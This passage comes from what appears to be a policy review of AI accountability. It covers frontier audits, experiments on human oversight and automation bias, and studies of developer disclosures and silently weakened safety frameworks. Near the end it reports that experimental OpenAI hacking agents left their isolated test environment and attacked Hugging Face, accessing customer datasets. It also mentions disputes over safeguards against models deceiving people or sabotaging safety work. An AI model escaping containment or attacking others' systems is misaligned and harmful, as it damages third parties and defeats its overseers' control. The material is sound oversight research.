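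*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes what a serious audit of a leading developer would involve. Auditors would check the company's safety and security claims using confidential information, which could include the inner workings of its models, training records and staff interviews. They would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally. Developers change their systems constantly, and a finding could become misleading within days or weeks, so the audit would combine periodic reviews with continuous automated monitoring.

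The proposal has four "AI Assurance Levels", which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves:

- Level 1 is the best of current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly vouch for a particular system. The paper recommends it as a starting point for all frontier AI.
- Level 2 gives auditors more confidential information and a view of risks across the company. It is the near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
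- Level 3 would take less on trust, but it is not yet technically or organisationally feasible.
- Level 4 would let auditors rule out any significant deception by the company. It is not yet feasible either.

In Gujarat, an engineer with sampling equipment could expose a false reading in one visit, whereas AI auditors cannot yet rule out deception even when a company cooperates. Several contributors to the paper work for organisations that test AI systems and could gain business from more auditing, but this interest gives them little reason to understate what auditors can already do.

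### Who chooses the auditor

The lesson from Gujarat about who hires the auditor applies directly to AI, because Illinois will require large developers to hire their own auditors and the companies in the White House accord are already hiring theirs. Brundage and colleagues recommend accreditation, disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that stop companies shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers. They also want a body that audits the auditors, and say that ways to make auditors less financially dependent on the companies they audit "should also be urgently explored".

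The trial suggests that reform should start with how auditors are paid. Gujarat's auditors were falsifying more than a quarter of their readings even though the state already had certification, rotation and the threat of disqualification. Large AI developers could pay into a common fund, much as they will pay for New York's new oversight office, and a public body could choose the auditors. The body that audits the auditors could also repeat some of their tests without warning.

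Random assignment of auditors would be harder to copy, because few organisations can audit a frontier developer and each would need time to learn how the company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments longer than a year may be better in complex settings.

### Who can act on the findings

In the year before the trial, Gujarat's regulator cut off water or electricity at about a tenth of the plants that submitted audits. SB 53's fines are a much weaker threat to a large developer.

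Other people can also act if they have leverage over the company. Diners can eat elsewhere, and unions can organise. Families on housing benefit and many potential victims of a frontier model have no such leverage, so they depend on a regulator or a court.

Publicity also has to identify the company, and California's yearly summaries of incident reports are anonymised, so they cannot put public pressure on a particular developer as an OSHA press release can. Anonymity gives companies less reason to avoid looking for incidents that they would have to report. That concern applies less to OSHA's press releases, which named employers for violations that OSHA's own inspectors had found. California could similarly keep promptly filed incident reports confidential while naming developers that it catches breaking their own frameworks.

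### Whether anyone knows the fix

Companies in these industries mostly knew what to do once they had a reason to do it. OSHA announced penalties of $73,275 against a poultry plant in Georgia for problems that included missing guardrails and flexible cords used in place of fixed wiring. *The Impact of Pollution Prevention on Toxic Environmental Releases* (Ranson, Cox and colleagues) counted 370,000 projects to reduce pollution at its source, carried out between 1991 and 2012 by plants in the Toxics Release Inventory.

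Some AI problems have known fixes. A welfare office can correct bad income records, and a frontier developer can tighten its security or monitor models it had left unmonitored. An audit could plausibly speed up such repairs. But nobody knows how to make a general-purpose model resist every attempt to get around its safeguards. An auditor who finds this weakness can recommend extra layers of protection or narrower use, but has no known fix to recommend that is comparable to a guardrail on a machine.

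The studies therefore support treating audits, inspections and publicity as complements to technical mitigations. In Gujarat, the audits gave plants a reason to clean their waste water, but the plants still had to clean it. None of the studies compared pollution from audited plants without pollution controls with pollution from unaudited plants that had them.

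## Experiments on people overseeing AI decisions

A human overseer checks an AI system's decisions as it makes them, whereas auditors and inspectors visit a company from time to time. Lawmakers often turn to human oversight when engineers cannot make a system reliable. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) observed that people increasingly see human involvement as a necessary safeguard against problems such as algorithmic bias. Human oversight is also easier to study than an audit, because a researcher can give hundreds of volunteers AI recommendations, make some of them wrong on purpose, and count how many errors the volunteers catch.

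### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, "in particular where such risks persist despite the application of other requirements". The Act therefore treats oversight as a partial substitute for technical mitigations, and providers must still meet the other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy.

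Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The provider must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

Constantino (2025) argues in *Accountable AI* that Article 14 works together with Article 26, which gives oversight duties to deployers. Some lawyers think Article 14 binds only developers. Deployers' duties matter in practice because a caseworker needs enough time to use the override button a vendor builds, and only the welfare office can provide that time.

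### How often people follow wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

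| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a lot, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the images wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The table does not show how they would have done without a suggestion. In a simulation cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, 223 health professionals were significantly less accurate with wrong advice than with no advice. A doctor who has seen the AI's wrong answer can therefore be worse at catching the error than one who has not.

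How many errors people catch also depends on the kind of error. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. Participants caught 82% of errors such as a wrong digit, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that they had to understand the reporting rules to recognise. Nobody did the task without AI suggestions, so some of these misses probably came from the difficulty of the rules rather than trust in the AI. But participants with favourable views of AI missed more errors than sceptics did.

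Volunteers paid a few pounds may not try as hard as professionals whose work depends on the answer. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four all used experts doing tasks from their own field, and the studies that did find bias among such experts found much weaker evidence of it. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, doctors who had received a chatbot's assessments wrote notes that were indistinguishable from those of doctors who had not. That suggests the doctors were not copying the chatbot, although the trial did not test whether they would catch its mistakes.

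The mammography results show that expertise alone is not enough. The readers were radiologists doing a familiar task, and the suggestions still misled most of them.

### Biased recommendations

Discrimination is harder to catch than a wrong digit, because each decision may look reasonable by itself. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people in the United States to screen job applicants. For each job, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Of the four applicants who were about equally qualified, two were white and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic.

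Without AI advice, participants chose white and non-white applicants at similar rates. When the AI recommended only one group for a high-status job, participants favoured that group about 90% of the time. When the AI's bias was milder, which the researchers modelled on real language models, participants' choices did not differ significantly from the AI's. The advice swayed even participants who rated it as poor.

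The applicants in this experiment were equally qualified, so no single choice was a mistake. The experiment shows why an individual reviewer is badly placed to stop discrimination, which may be visible only across many decisions. It does not show that people would reject a clearly better applicant on an AI's advice.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a similar test with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, described by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Participants chose between pairs of applicants for jobs or loans. About a third decided alone, another third had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had advice from a "generic" AI that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told this last group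 that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI, which was discriminatory, as the fair one. They did not follow either closely, choosing the applicant with the clearly better grade only about 55% of the time. Yet those who decided alone tended to favour women, while those with the generic AI favoured men. Gaudeul and colleagues see this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. The professionals overrode the fair AI to suit their own preferences and followed the generic one more often when it agreed with them.

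The warning was not enough to prevent discrimination, but the experiment cannot show whether it helped, because no group used the generic AI without it. The professionals also had a financial reason to accept the AI's advice, since they earned more if their chosen applicant performed well, and the generic AI predicted performance more accurately than the fair one (roughly 91% compared with 85%).

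### Whether a person improves on the AI

An overseer who catches some errors may also overrule the AI when it is right. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) compared people, AI systems and the two together across 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In over 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, much as an overseer would.

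People working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two, people or AI, was better alone. The combination did 0.46 better than people alone when people were better than the AI, and 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. One set of experiments in the review shows the difference clearly, because the AI was equally accurate in both tasks.

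| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In the bird task, the person cut the AI's errors from 27 in 100 to 10, but in the hotel task, the person raised them to 31. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

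This gives some support to using oversight where engineering is weak, because people add most to systems that perform worse than they do. Oversight may therefore add less as AI improves, and systems have improved greatly since 2023. However, oversight can improve safety even when it lowers average accuracy. A reviewer who prevents one death is worth having even if they also wrongly overrule ten harmless decisions.

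### What helps people catch errors

Companies often add explanations of the AI's reasoning to help reviewers. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor showing the AI's confidence made a significant difference on average. But according to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easier than solving the problem from scratch, and can increase it otherwise. An explanation that points to the payslip behind a fraud flag might help a caseworker, while a list of statistical weights might only make the flag look more authoritative. The type of explanation may also matter. An experiment on parole decisions reports its result in its title, *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026).

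A more promising method is to have people decide before they see the AI's answer. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that this reduces over-reliance. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared a group from the US military academy at West Point with the general public, also recorded people's own answers before showing them the AI's. In both groups, people switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice less than 10% of the time. The method takes longer, though, because the reviewer has to do the whole task.

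The evidence that training helps is weak. Wilson and colleagues had some participants take a test of unconscious racial associations before screening CVs. Selection of applicants who did not fit racial stereotypes rose by about 13%, but none of the direct comparisons between groups was statistically significant. Practice may not help much either. In an opinion article in The Parliament Magazine, researchers reported finding that people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

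More time probably helps with some tasks. Beck and colleagues found no simple correlation between time spent and accuracy, but slower participants did catch more errors once the analysis controlled for factors such as age and attitudes to AI. They also raised more false alarms. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work with AI, notes that the effect of time pressure on automation bias may depend on the task.

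These experiments have tested personal accountability less directly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists it among the factors that automation bias appears to vary with. Beck and colleagues offered half their participants a bonus if they finished among the most accurate 10%, and it made no meaningful difference. But the bonus was 75 pence, which is very different from having to explain a wrongful eviction to a tribunal. It also matters whom the overseer answers to. In interviews after the Joint Research Centre's experiment, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, so making them more accountable to their employer might not protect applicants.

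### Green's argument against oversight requirements

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 such policies and argues that they can do harm. An earlier experiment by Green and Chen tested people making decisions about defendants awaiting trial. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, an algorithm's risk score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened racial disparities.

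Green objects first that people cannot do what these policies ask of them, and second that oversight therefore provides a false sense of security. If everyone assumes a reviewer will catch the errors, an agency can adopt a faulty algorithm it would otherwise struggle to defend, and oversight replaces repairs to the system.

Human oversight can also shift blame to the operator. In Green's example from Detroit, facial recognition contributed to a wrongful arrest, and officials blamed the people who had used it. In the welfare office, the vendor could argue that its software only gives advice, and managers could argue that the caseworker should have checked. The caseworker, who has the least control over the software, would take the blame, and the vendor would have less reason to improve it.

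Defenders of oversight reply that much of this evidence concerns badly designed jobs. The Parliament Magazine article, though critical of current practice, mentions British child welfare staff who corrected an algorithm's wrong advice. Participants in the Joint Research Centre's study asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right. An employer could provide both, and could also select better reviewers, reduce their caseloads and give them real authority to refuse a recommendation.

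Green doubts that better design would be enough. He proposes that, before seeking public approval, an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its planned oversight works. A well-designed oversight job should be able to pass such a test, so the disagreement is smaller than it might seem. The experiments since 2021 mostly support Green about reviewers who see the AI's answer first and have little else to go on. They do not show that every form of oversight fails, but they are a good reason to require an agency to prove that its own form works.

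### Testing compliance with Article 14

Article 14 does not specify how many errors an overseer must catch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to check compliance. In one, an auditor would use a checklist to ask whether the overseer has had training, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. This is inexpensive, but an overseer could meet every item and still miss every error. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment received an explicit warning about discrimination but still made discriminatory decisions.

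The alternative is to give overseers a set of right and wrong outputs and measure what they do. The test has to include both. Suppose an authority plants 100 wrong fraud flags and 100 correct ones in a caseworker's files. A caseworker who rejects half of all flags at random will catch about 50 of the wrong ones, which would look like useful oversight if the authority didn't also count the 50 or so correct flags the caseworker rejected.

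Such tests also need to be fairly large. If a caseworker catches 14 of 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be from 46% to 88%. With 140 out of 200, the range narrows to about 63% to 76%. Langer and colleagues add that results may not carry over to other settings, and that an organisation might need to repeat the test whenever the software or staff change. They suggest combining the methods by running experiments where a checklist does not give a clear answer. Some harms would remain hard to test for, because fairness has several definitions that no system can satisfy at once.

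### When an overseer is a real second layer

A caseworker who can block a suspension is more likely to provide an independent check if they look at evidence the software did not have and form a view before seeing its score. Research on medical diagnosis shows the value of separate judgement. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of over 40,000 diagnoses by people and machines. Combining the two gave better results than either alone, because they made different kinds of error.

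Human review is a safeguard in name only if the caseworker sees the score first, checks it against the same records and has a few minutes for each file. Small details of the job can have the same effect. When Beck and colleagues required participants to enter the right figure each time they rejected the AI's, participants rejected fewer figures and missed more errors. Overall accuracy did not fall, because they also rejected fewer correct figures. But an office that requires a written reason for overriding a flag but not for approving it should expect more wrong flags to get through.

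In nearly all these experiments, an AI gives advice and a person decides. The results provide little evidence about overseeing AI agents, which may take many actions before anyone checks them. A person overseeing an agent has to notice a problem without being asked about it and stop the agent before the damage is done.

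## Measurements of what AI companies disclose and carry out

To find out whether AI companies do what they have promised, researchers have collected the documents these companies publish and scored them against checklists. A laboratory experiment can show how often a reviewer catches a planted error, but it can't show whether a company keeps its promises.

These studies measure different things that are easy to confuse. Suppose a vendor of X-ray software promises to test its program every year on patients of all ages and to publish the results. Researchers could check whether it publishes anything (disclosure), whether it runs the promised tests (keeping a commitment) and whether the program misses fewer tumours than before (safety). A vendor can do well on one and badly on another. Most of the research concerns disclosure and commitments, because outsiders can read a document more easily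 than they can test a product.

### How much developers disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index has scored developers of general-purpose models since 2023. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition, which scores each company out of 100 using 100 indicators. The indicators cover what went into the model (such as data and computing power), the model itself (such as its capabilities and risks) and its use after release. A company meets an indicator by publishing enough information, whether or not the information is reassuring.

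| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Where the information came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | Researchers' searches of public documents |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | Reports that the companies submitted |
| 2025 | 13 | About 41 | Company reports for seven, researchers' searches for six |

The rise in 2024 seems to reflect a real increase in disclosure, because the indicators stayed the same and each company published new information on an average of 16.6 of them in its report. Asking companies directly before publicly ranking them apparently got them to reveal more.

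The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret because the researchers changed many of the indicators and scored some companies for the first time, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. Six companies scored in both years lost between 2 points (Amazon) and 37 points (Mistral), but tougher indicators could explain part of that. Missing reports could too, since companies that write their own reports score considerably higher and Mistral did not submit one in 2025. Some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power and energy used for its model in 2024 but not in 2025. The index is therefore better evidence that disclosure was low in 2025 than of how far it had fallen.

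Scores in 2025 ranged from 95 for IBM to 14 for xAI and Midjourney. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle, and Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to seek a high one. Companies that had signed the EU's Code of Practice scored slightly higher than those that had not, but this may be because open companies were more willing to sign, not because the Code made them more open.

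A high score is also weak evidence that outsiders can rely on the information. Developers publish many test results, but often with too little detail for anyone else to repeat the test. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, and a model trained on those questions may do well on a safety test without being safe.

### Whether companies kept their White House pledges

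The White House accord of 2026 followed eight voluntary pledges that sixteen companies made to the Biden administration in 2023 and 2024, on matters such as testing models for dangers, protecting model weights and reporting risks. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the pledges into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

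A company scored zero on an indicator if the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a zero does not prove that the company broke its promise. Only one of the eight pledges was a promise to report publicly. The lowest scores were for protecting model weights, where eleven companies got zero and the average was 17%. The results section gives the average as 22.9%, but it cannot be that high if eleven companies scored zero and none scored above two-thirds. A company might have excellent security but not describe it publicly, to avoid helping thieves. Still, each security indicator was met by at least one company, so some disclosure was evidently possible.

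High scores can also be misleading. Companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated audio and images, but half of them made no such models and mostly passed by default. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child abuse material. The pledge was so vague that any constructive step was enough. Vague wording was also a main reason the two scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of the scores.

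Nobody scored the companies before they signed, so the study cannot show whether the pledges changed their conduct. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' existing practices fitted the pledges better. They recommend that companies publish a report six months after making such a pledge, explaining what they did and whether they would have done it anyway. Under the 2026 accord, auditors' findings go to each company's board, so anyone who tries to score it from public documents may face the same difficulty.

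### What safety frameworks promise

Safety frameworks are more specific than the White House pledges, and SB 53 lets California fine a large developer for breaking its own framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the frameworks that twelve companies published after a 2024 summit in Seoul, using 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A firm promise ("we will") scored higher than a discretionary one ("we may consider"), which a company can hardly break.

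Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, and seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors. The criteria were deliberately demanding and the field is young, so low scores are unsurprising. But a company that combined the best provisions its peers had already adopted would have scored 54%, so much of the shortfall comes from commitments that companies could make today.

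The scores rate companies' written frameworks, and a company may act better or worse than its framework. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card (a summary of a model's properties and test results), despite having committed to share evaluation results. The draft of xAI's framework had set specific capability thresholds. Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks, and the final framework, published in August, no longer contained them. Stelling and her co-authors worked at SaferAI, a non-profit that had helped write G42's framework, which ranked third.

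### How the promises change

A company can revise a commitment before keeping it becomes inconvenient. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions of seven developers' frameworks. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered, for instance, when a commitment applied, how binding it was or what action a test result required. For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the developer's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post, would learn that this commitment had changed and in which direction.

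The answer depends on how much credit a vague account deserves, so Zhu used two measures. Suppose a developer cuts the number of outside teams that must test a model from two to one:

| What the developer's account contains | Strict measure | Lenient measure |
|---|---|---|
| "We now require one outside team instead of two" | Announced | Announced |
| "We updated our approach to outside testing" | Silent | Not silent |
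| Nothing about outside testing | Silent | Silent |

Eight of the twelve revisions were published with some explanation of what had changed. Those eight revisions contained 392 material changes, of which 64% were undisclosed by the strict measure and 30% by the lenient one. For example, one of Google DeepMind's thresholds was originally AI that substantially accelerates research, "e.g. 2x", compared with 2020–2024 rates. The revised version removed the number and referred only to "historical rates", while the announcement described the capability levels as "sharpened".

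Zhu also found that 230 of 306 changes to existing commitments, or 75%, weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document or a non-binding section. On the strict measure, 70% of these changes were silent, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. The 75% figure excludes 173 entirely new commitments, and counting those as changes lowers the share to about 48%. A new commitment may not make up for a lost one, but the 75% figure alone does not show that the frameworks became weaker overall. The silent changes also do not prove that developers meant to hide anything, since the staff who write a changelog may be keener to describe what they have added.

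A Claude model did the first pass of the coding, and Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 entries individually and spot-checked the rest. Other runs and other Claude models repeated some or all of the coding, and Zhu settled the disputed entries, but no second person did the coding independently. The models agreed closely on what had changed and in which direction, but their agreement on whether the developer had announced a change fell below the usual threshold for even tentative conclusions.

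Most of those disagreements were about whether an announcement was full or partial, which affects only the strict measure. On a sample of fifty commitments, two other models produced strict rates of 52% and 55%, compared with Zhu's 58%. The lenient figure of 30% is therefore more dependable, although the strict figure looks roughly right. Counting whole sections of a framework instead of single commitments lowers the lenient figure to 20% and the strict figure to 49%. A human check would still be valuable, particularly because the frameworks the Claude models coded included those of Anthropic, which makes the models.

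One simple remedy is a redline, a marked-up copy that shows every edit. Anthropic was the only developer to publish redlines, and it did so for five of its seven revisions. It did not publish one for the largest revision, version 3.0, which made 86 material changes.

### After SB 53 and the EU Code

SB 53 requires a large developer to justify any material change to its framework, and the EU Code requires a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed. If these duties made companies more open, we would expect fewer silent changes after SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Zhu's figures for the eight revisions allow a rough comparison.

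| Revised framework | Material changes | Silent (strict) | Silent (lenient) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before 2026** | | | |
| Anthropic 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| OpenAI 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| **From 2026** | | | |
| Anthropic 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| Google DeepMind 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% |

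Overall, the strict rate rose from 60% to 67%. But most of the companies in the later group were not in the earlier one, and the rates for the two companies in both groups moved in opposite directions. The rise could easily come from adding Meta and Microsoft to the comparison, so Zhu makes no causal claim. There is no sign in these figures that the law reduced silent changes, but there were too few revisions to rule out a modest benefit.

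A company may also be able to meet both duties while disclosing little. It can explain in general terms why it made safeguards "less prescriptive" without listing the ones it relaxed. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change and state whether it strengthens or weakens safeguards. The European AI Office could already check for changes a company didn't mention, because signatories must send it each update within five business days.

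Zhu found no explanation for any of xAI's four revisions. One revision, made between December 2025 and June 2026, contained 44 material changes, 24 of which weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. The lack of an explanation seems inconsistent with SB 53's requirement to publish a justification for a "material modification", although the statute does not define that term.

The new rules have also led Anthropic and OpenAI to each publish a compliance framework separate from their older safety policies. Anthropic's framework has a changelog describing four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but the company has withdrawn the first three, so nobody can check the changelog against them.

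Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, had accused OpenAI of not following its own compliance framework. The framework, published in May 2026, commits OpenAI to placing each new model in one of three risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI published no tiers for its three major releases between June and September. It did publish assessments under an older policy, the Preparedness Framework, but according to the Midas Project that policy does not cover loss of control. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance and that the newer document explains how its existing practices meet the legal requirements.

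*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes an earlier dispute over the wording of a promise by OpenAI. In February, the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project argued that this level required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety work, and that OpenAI had not applied them. OpenAI answered that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not. The company conceded that its wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test for such independence.

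Both disputes show the value of publishing a framework, which gives outsiders something to check. The Midas Project could make its case only because OpenAI had written its promises down. But in both cases the company interpreted its own rules, and outsiders could not settle the argument.

The attorney general's office told Fortune in February that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. The office became more active after OpenAI's models attacked another company's systems in July. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) described a formal investigation of that incident and broader monitoring of AI companies' compliance with state law. The state sued OpenAI in November. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable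 Relief* cites older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance rather than SB 53, although an unfair-competition claim can rest on a violation of another statute.

### New York's law on hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 has been in effect longer than SB 53. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion have had to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and ethnic group. If it advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 40% divided by 50%, or 0.8. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking that law.

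For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators searched for the documents that the law required of 391 employers, as a job seeker might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, which covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, weighs it more heavily than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use identical software and only one might have to publish an audit. Because employers decide for themselves whether they meet the definition, outsiders can count those that comply but not those that break the law. The paper's title refers to this situation.

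Employers may also have a financial reason to stay silent. Fines are at most $1,500 a day per violation, or $547,500 a year, while a published audit could help someone bring a much larger discrimination claim. Nearly all the ratios in the published audits were above 0.8, perhaps because the tools were fair, or perhaps because employers with worse results kept them private. In the theory of voluntary disclosure, buyers treat silence as bad news, but a job applicant in New York cannot tell whether a silent employer has a biased tool or no tool.

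Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours looking for audits and found 116 published by November 2024. Many lacked data on some applicants' sex or ethnicity, which can hide a disparity. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, so that women's selection rate is 0.84 times men's, but also advances 10 of 50 applicants who did not state their sex. If all 50 were women, the true ratio would be about 0.69. When Gerchick and colleagues allowed for such gaps, they found that many tools' ratios could fall below 0.8. The city seemed to keep no public collection of audits, and some employers posted new audits over old ones at the same web address, which makes it hard to see whether a tool has improved.

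The city's enforcement was weak as well. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the state comptroller's review of the responsible city department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. The department relied on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. Its staff had found one problem when they reviewed 32 companies' published audits, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential problems among the same 32.

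The law's poor results are therefore weak evidence of what an enforced version would achieve. The department accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reported in November that the department had a new commissioner, more money and staff, and an interest in algorithmic decisions. Enforcement may now be strong enough to test the law properly.

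The law also led some employers to stop using AI hiring tools altogether, even though nobody was enforcing it, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). Whether that would reduce or increase discrimination depends on whether the tools were more or less biased than the recruiters who took over.

*Null Compliance* concludes that researchers cannot tell whether the law has reduced discrimination. They might be able to tell by sending matched fictitious applications to employers in New York and to similar employers in cities without such a law, before and after the department steps up its enforcement. If the gap in responses between ethnic groups narrowed only in New York, the law would be a likely cause.

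### Whether systems became safer

The best-known evidence that publicity improved AI systems themselves comes from face analysis. *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested commercial programs from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii (sold under the name Face++) that classify a face as male or female. On 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from six countries, the programs made very few mistakes on lighter-skinned men but many on darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru published the results with the companies' names.

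Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and added programs from Amazon and Kairos.

| Company | Named in the first audit? | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | Error rate, second audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
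| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies had improved greatly, while the other two, Amazon and Kairos, had error rates much like those of the named companies in the first audit. If the whole industry had been improving at the same pace for other reasons, Amazon and Kairos should have done better, so the study is stronger evidence than a before-and-after test of the named companies alone.

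The comparison is still not an experiment, because nobody knows how Amazon and Kairos would have performed in the first audit. They may have started out worse and improved just as fast. The researchers also did not choose the named companies at random, and those companies might already have been working harder on the problem. With only three companies, coincidence could also have affected the result. The audit probably sped up the improvements, but the evidence does not show by how much.

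The second audit also used the same photographs, so a company could have improved more on those photographs than on other faces. And a lower error rate doesn't necessarily make a program safe. Police could use an accurate face-analysis system to monitor peaceful protesters, for example.

This audit had advantages that audits of frontier models often lack. Anyone with access to the software could repeat the test, the correct answers were known, and companies could reduce the errors by training on more varied faces.

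A public authority could run a stronger version of the study on hiring software or the welfare office's fraud software. It could test twenty vendors' products, immediately publish the results for ten chosen at random, and retest all twenty with new cases a year later before publishing the rest. If the ten named products improved more than the others, publicity would be the most likely reason. The delay would leave some customers uninformed for a year, so the authority would have to disclose any fault that put people in serious danger immediately.

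## Case reports of accountability after an AI system failed

An investigation of a serious failure can uncover facts that no company puts in its safety framework, such as when staff first noticed a problem and what they did about it. Official inquiries, lawsuits and company reports have documented several AI failures in this detail. The same four questions apply to each: which technical mitigation failed, who discovered the failure and how, what the accountability regime did, and what changed afterwards.

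### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of experimental agents when they left their isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), California says about 700 agents attacked for roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets.

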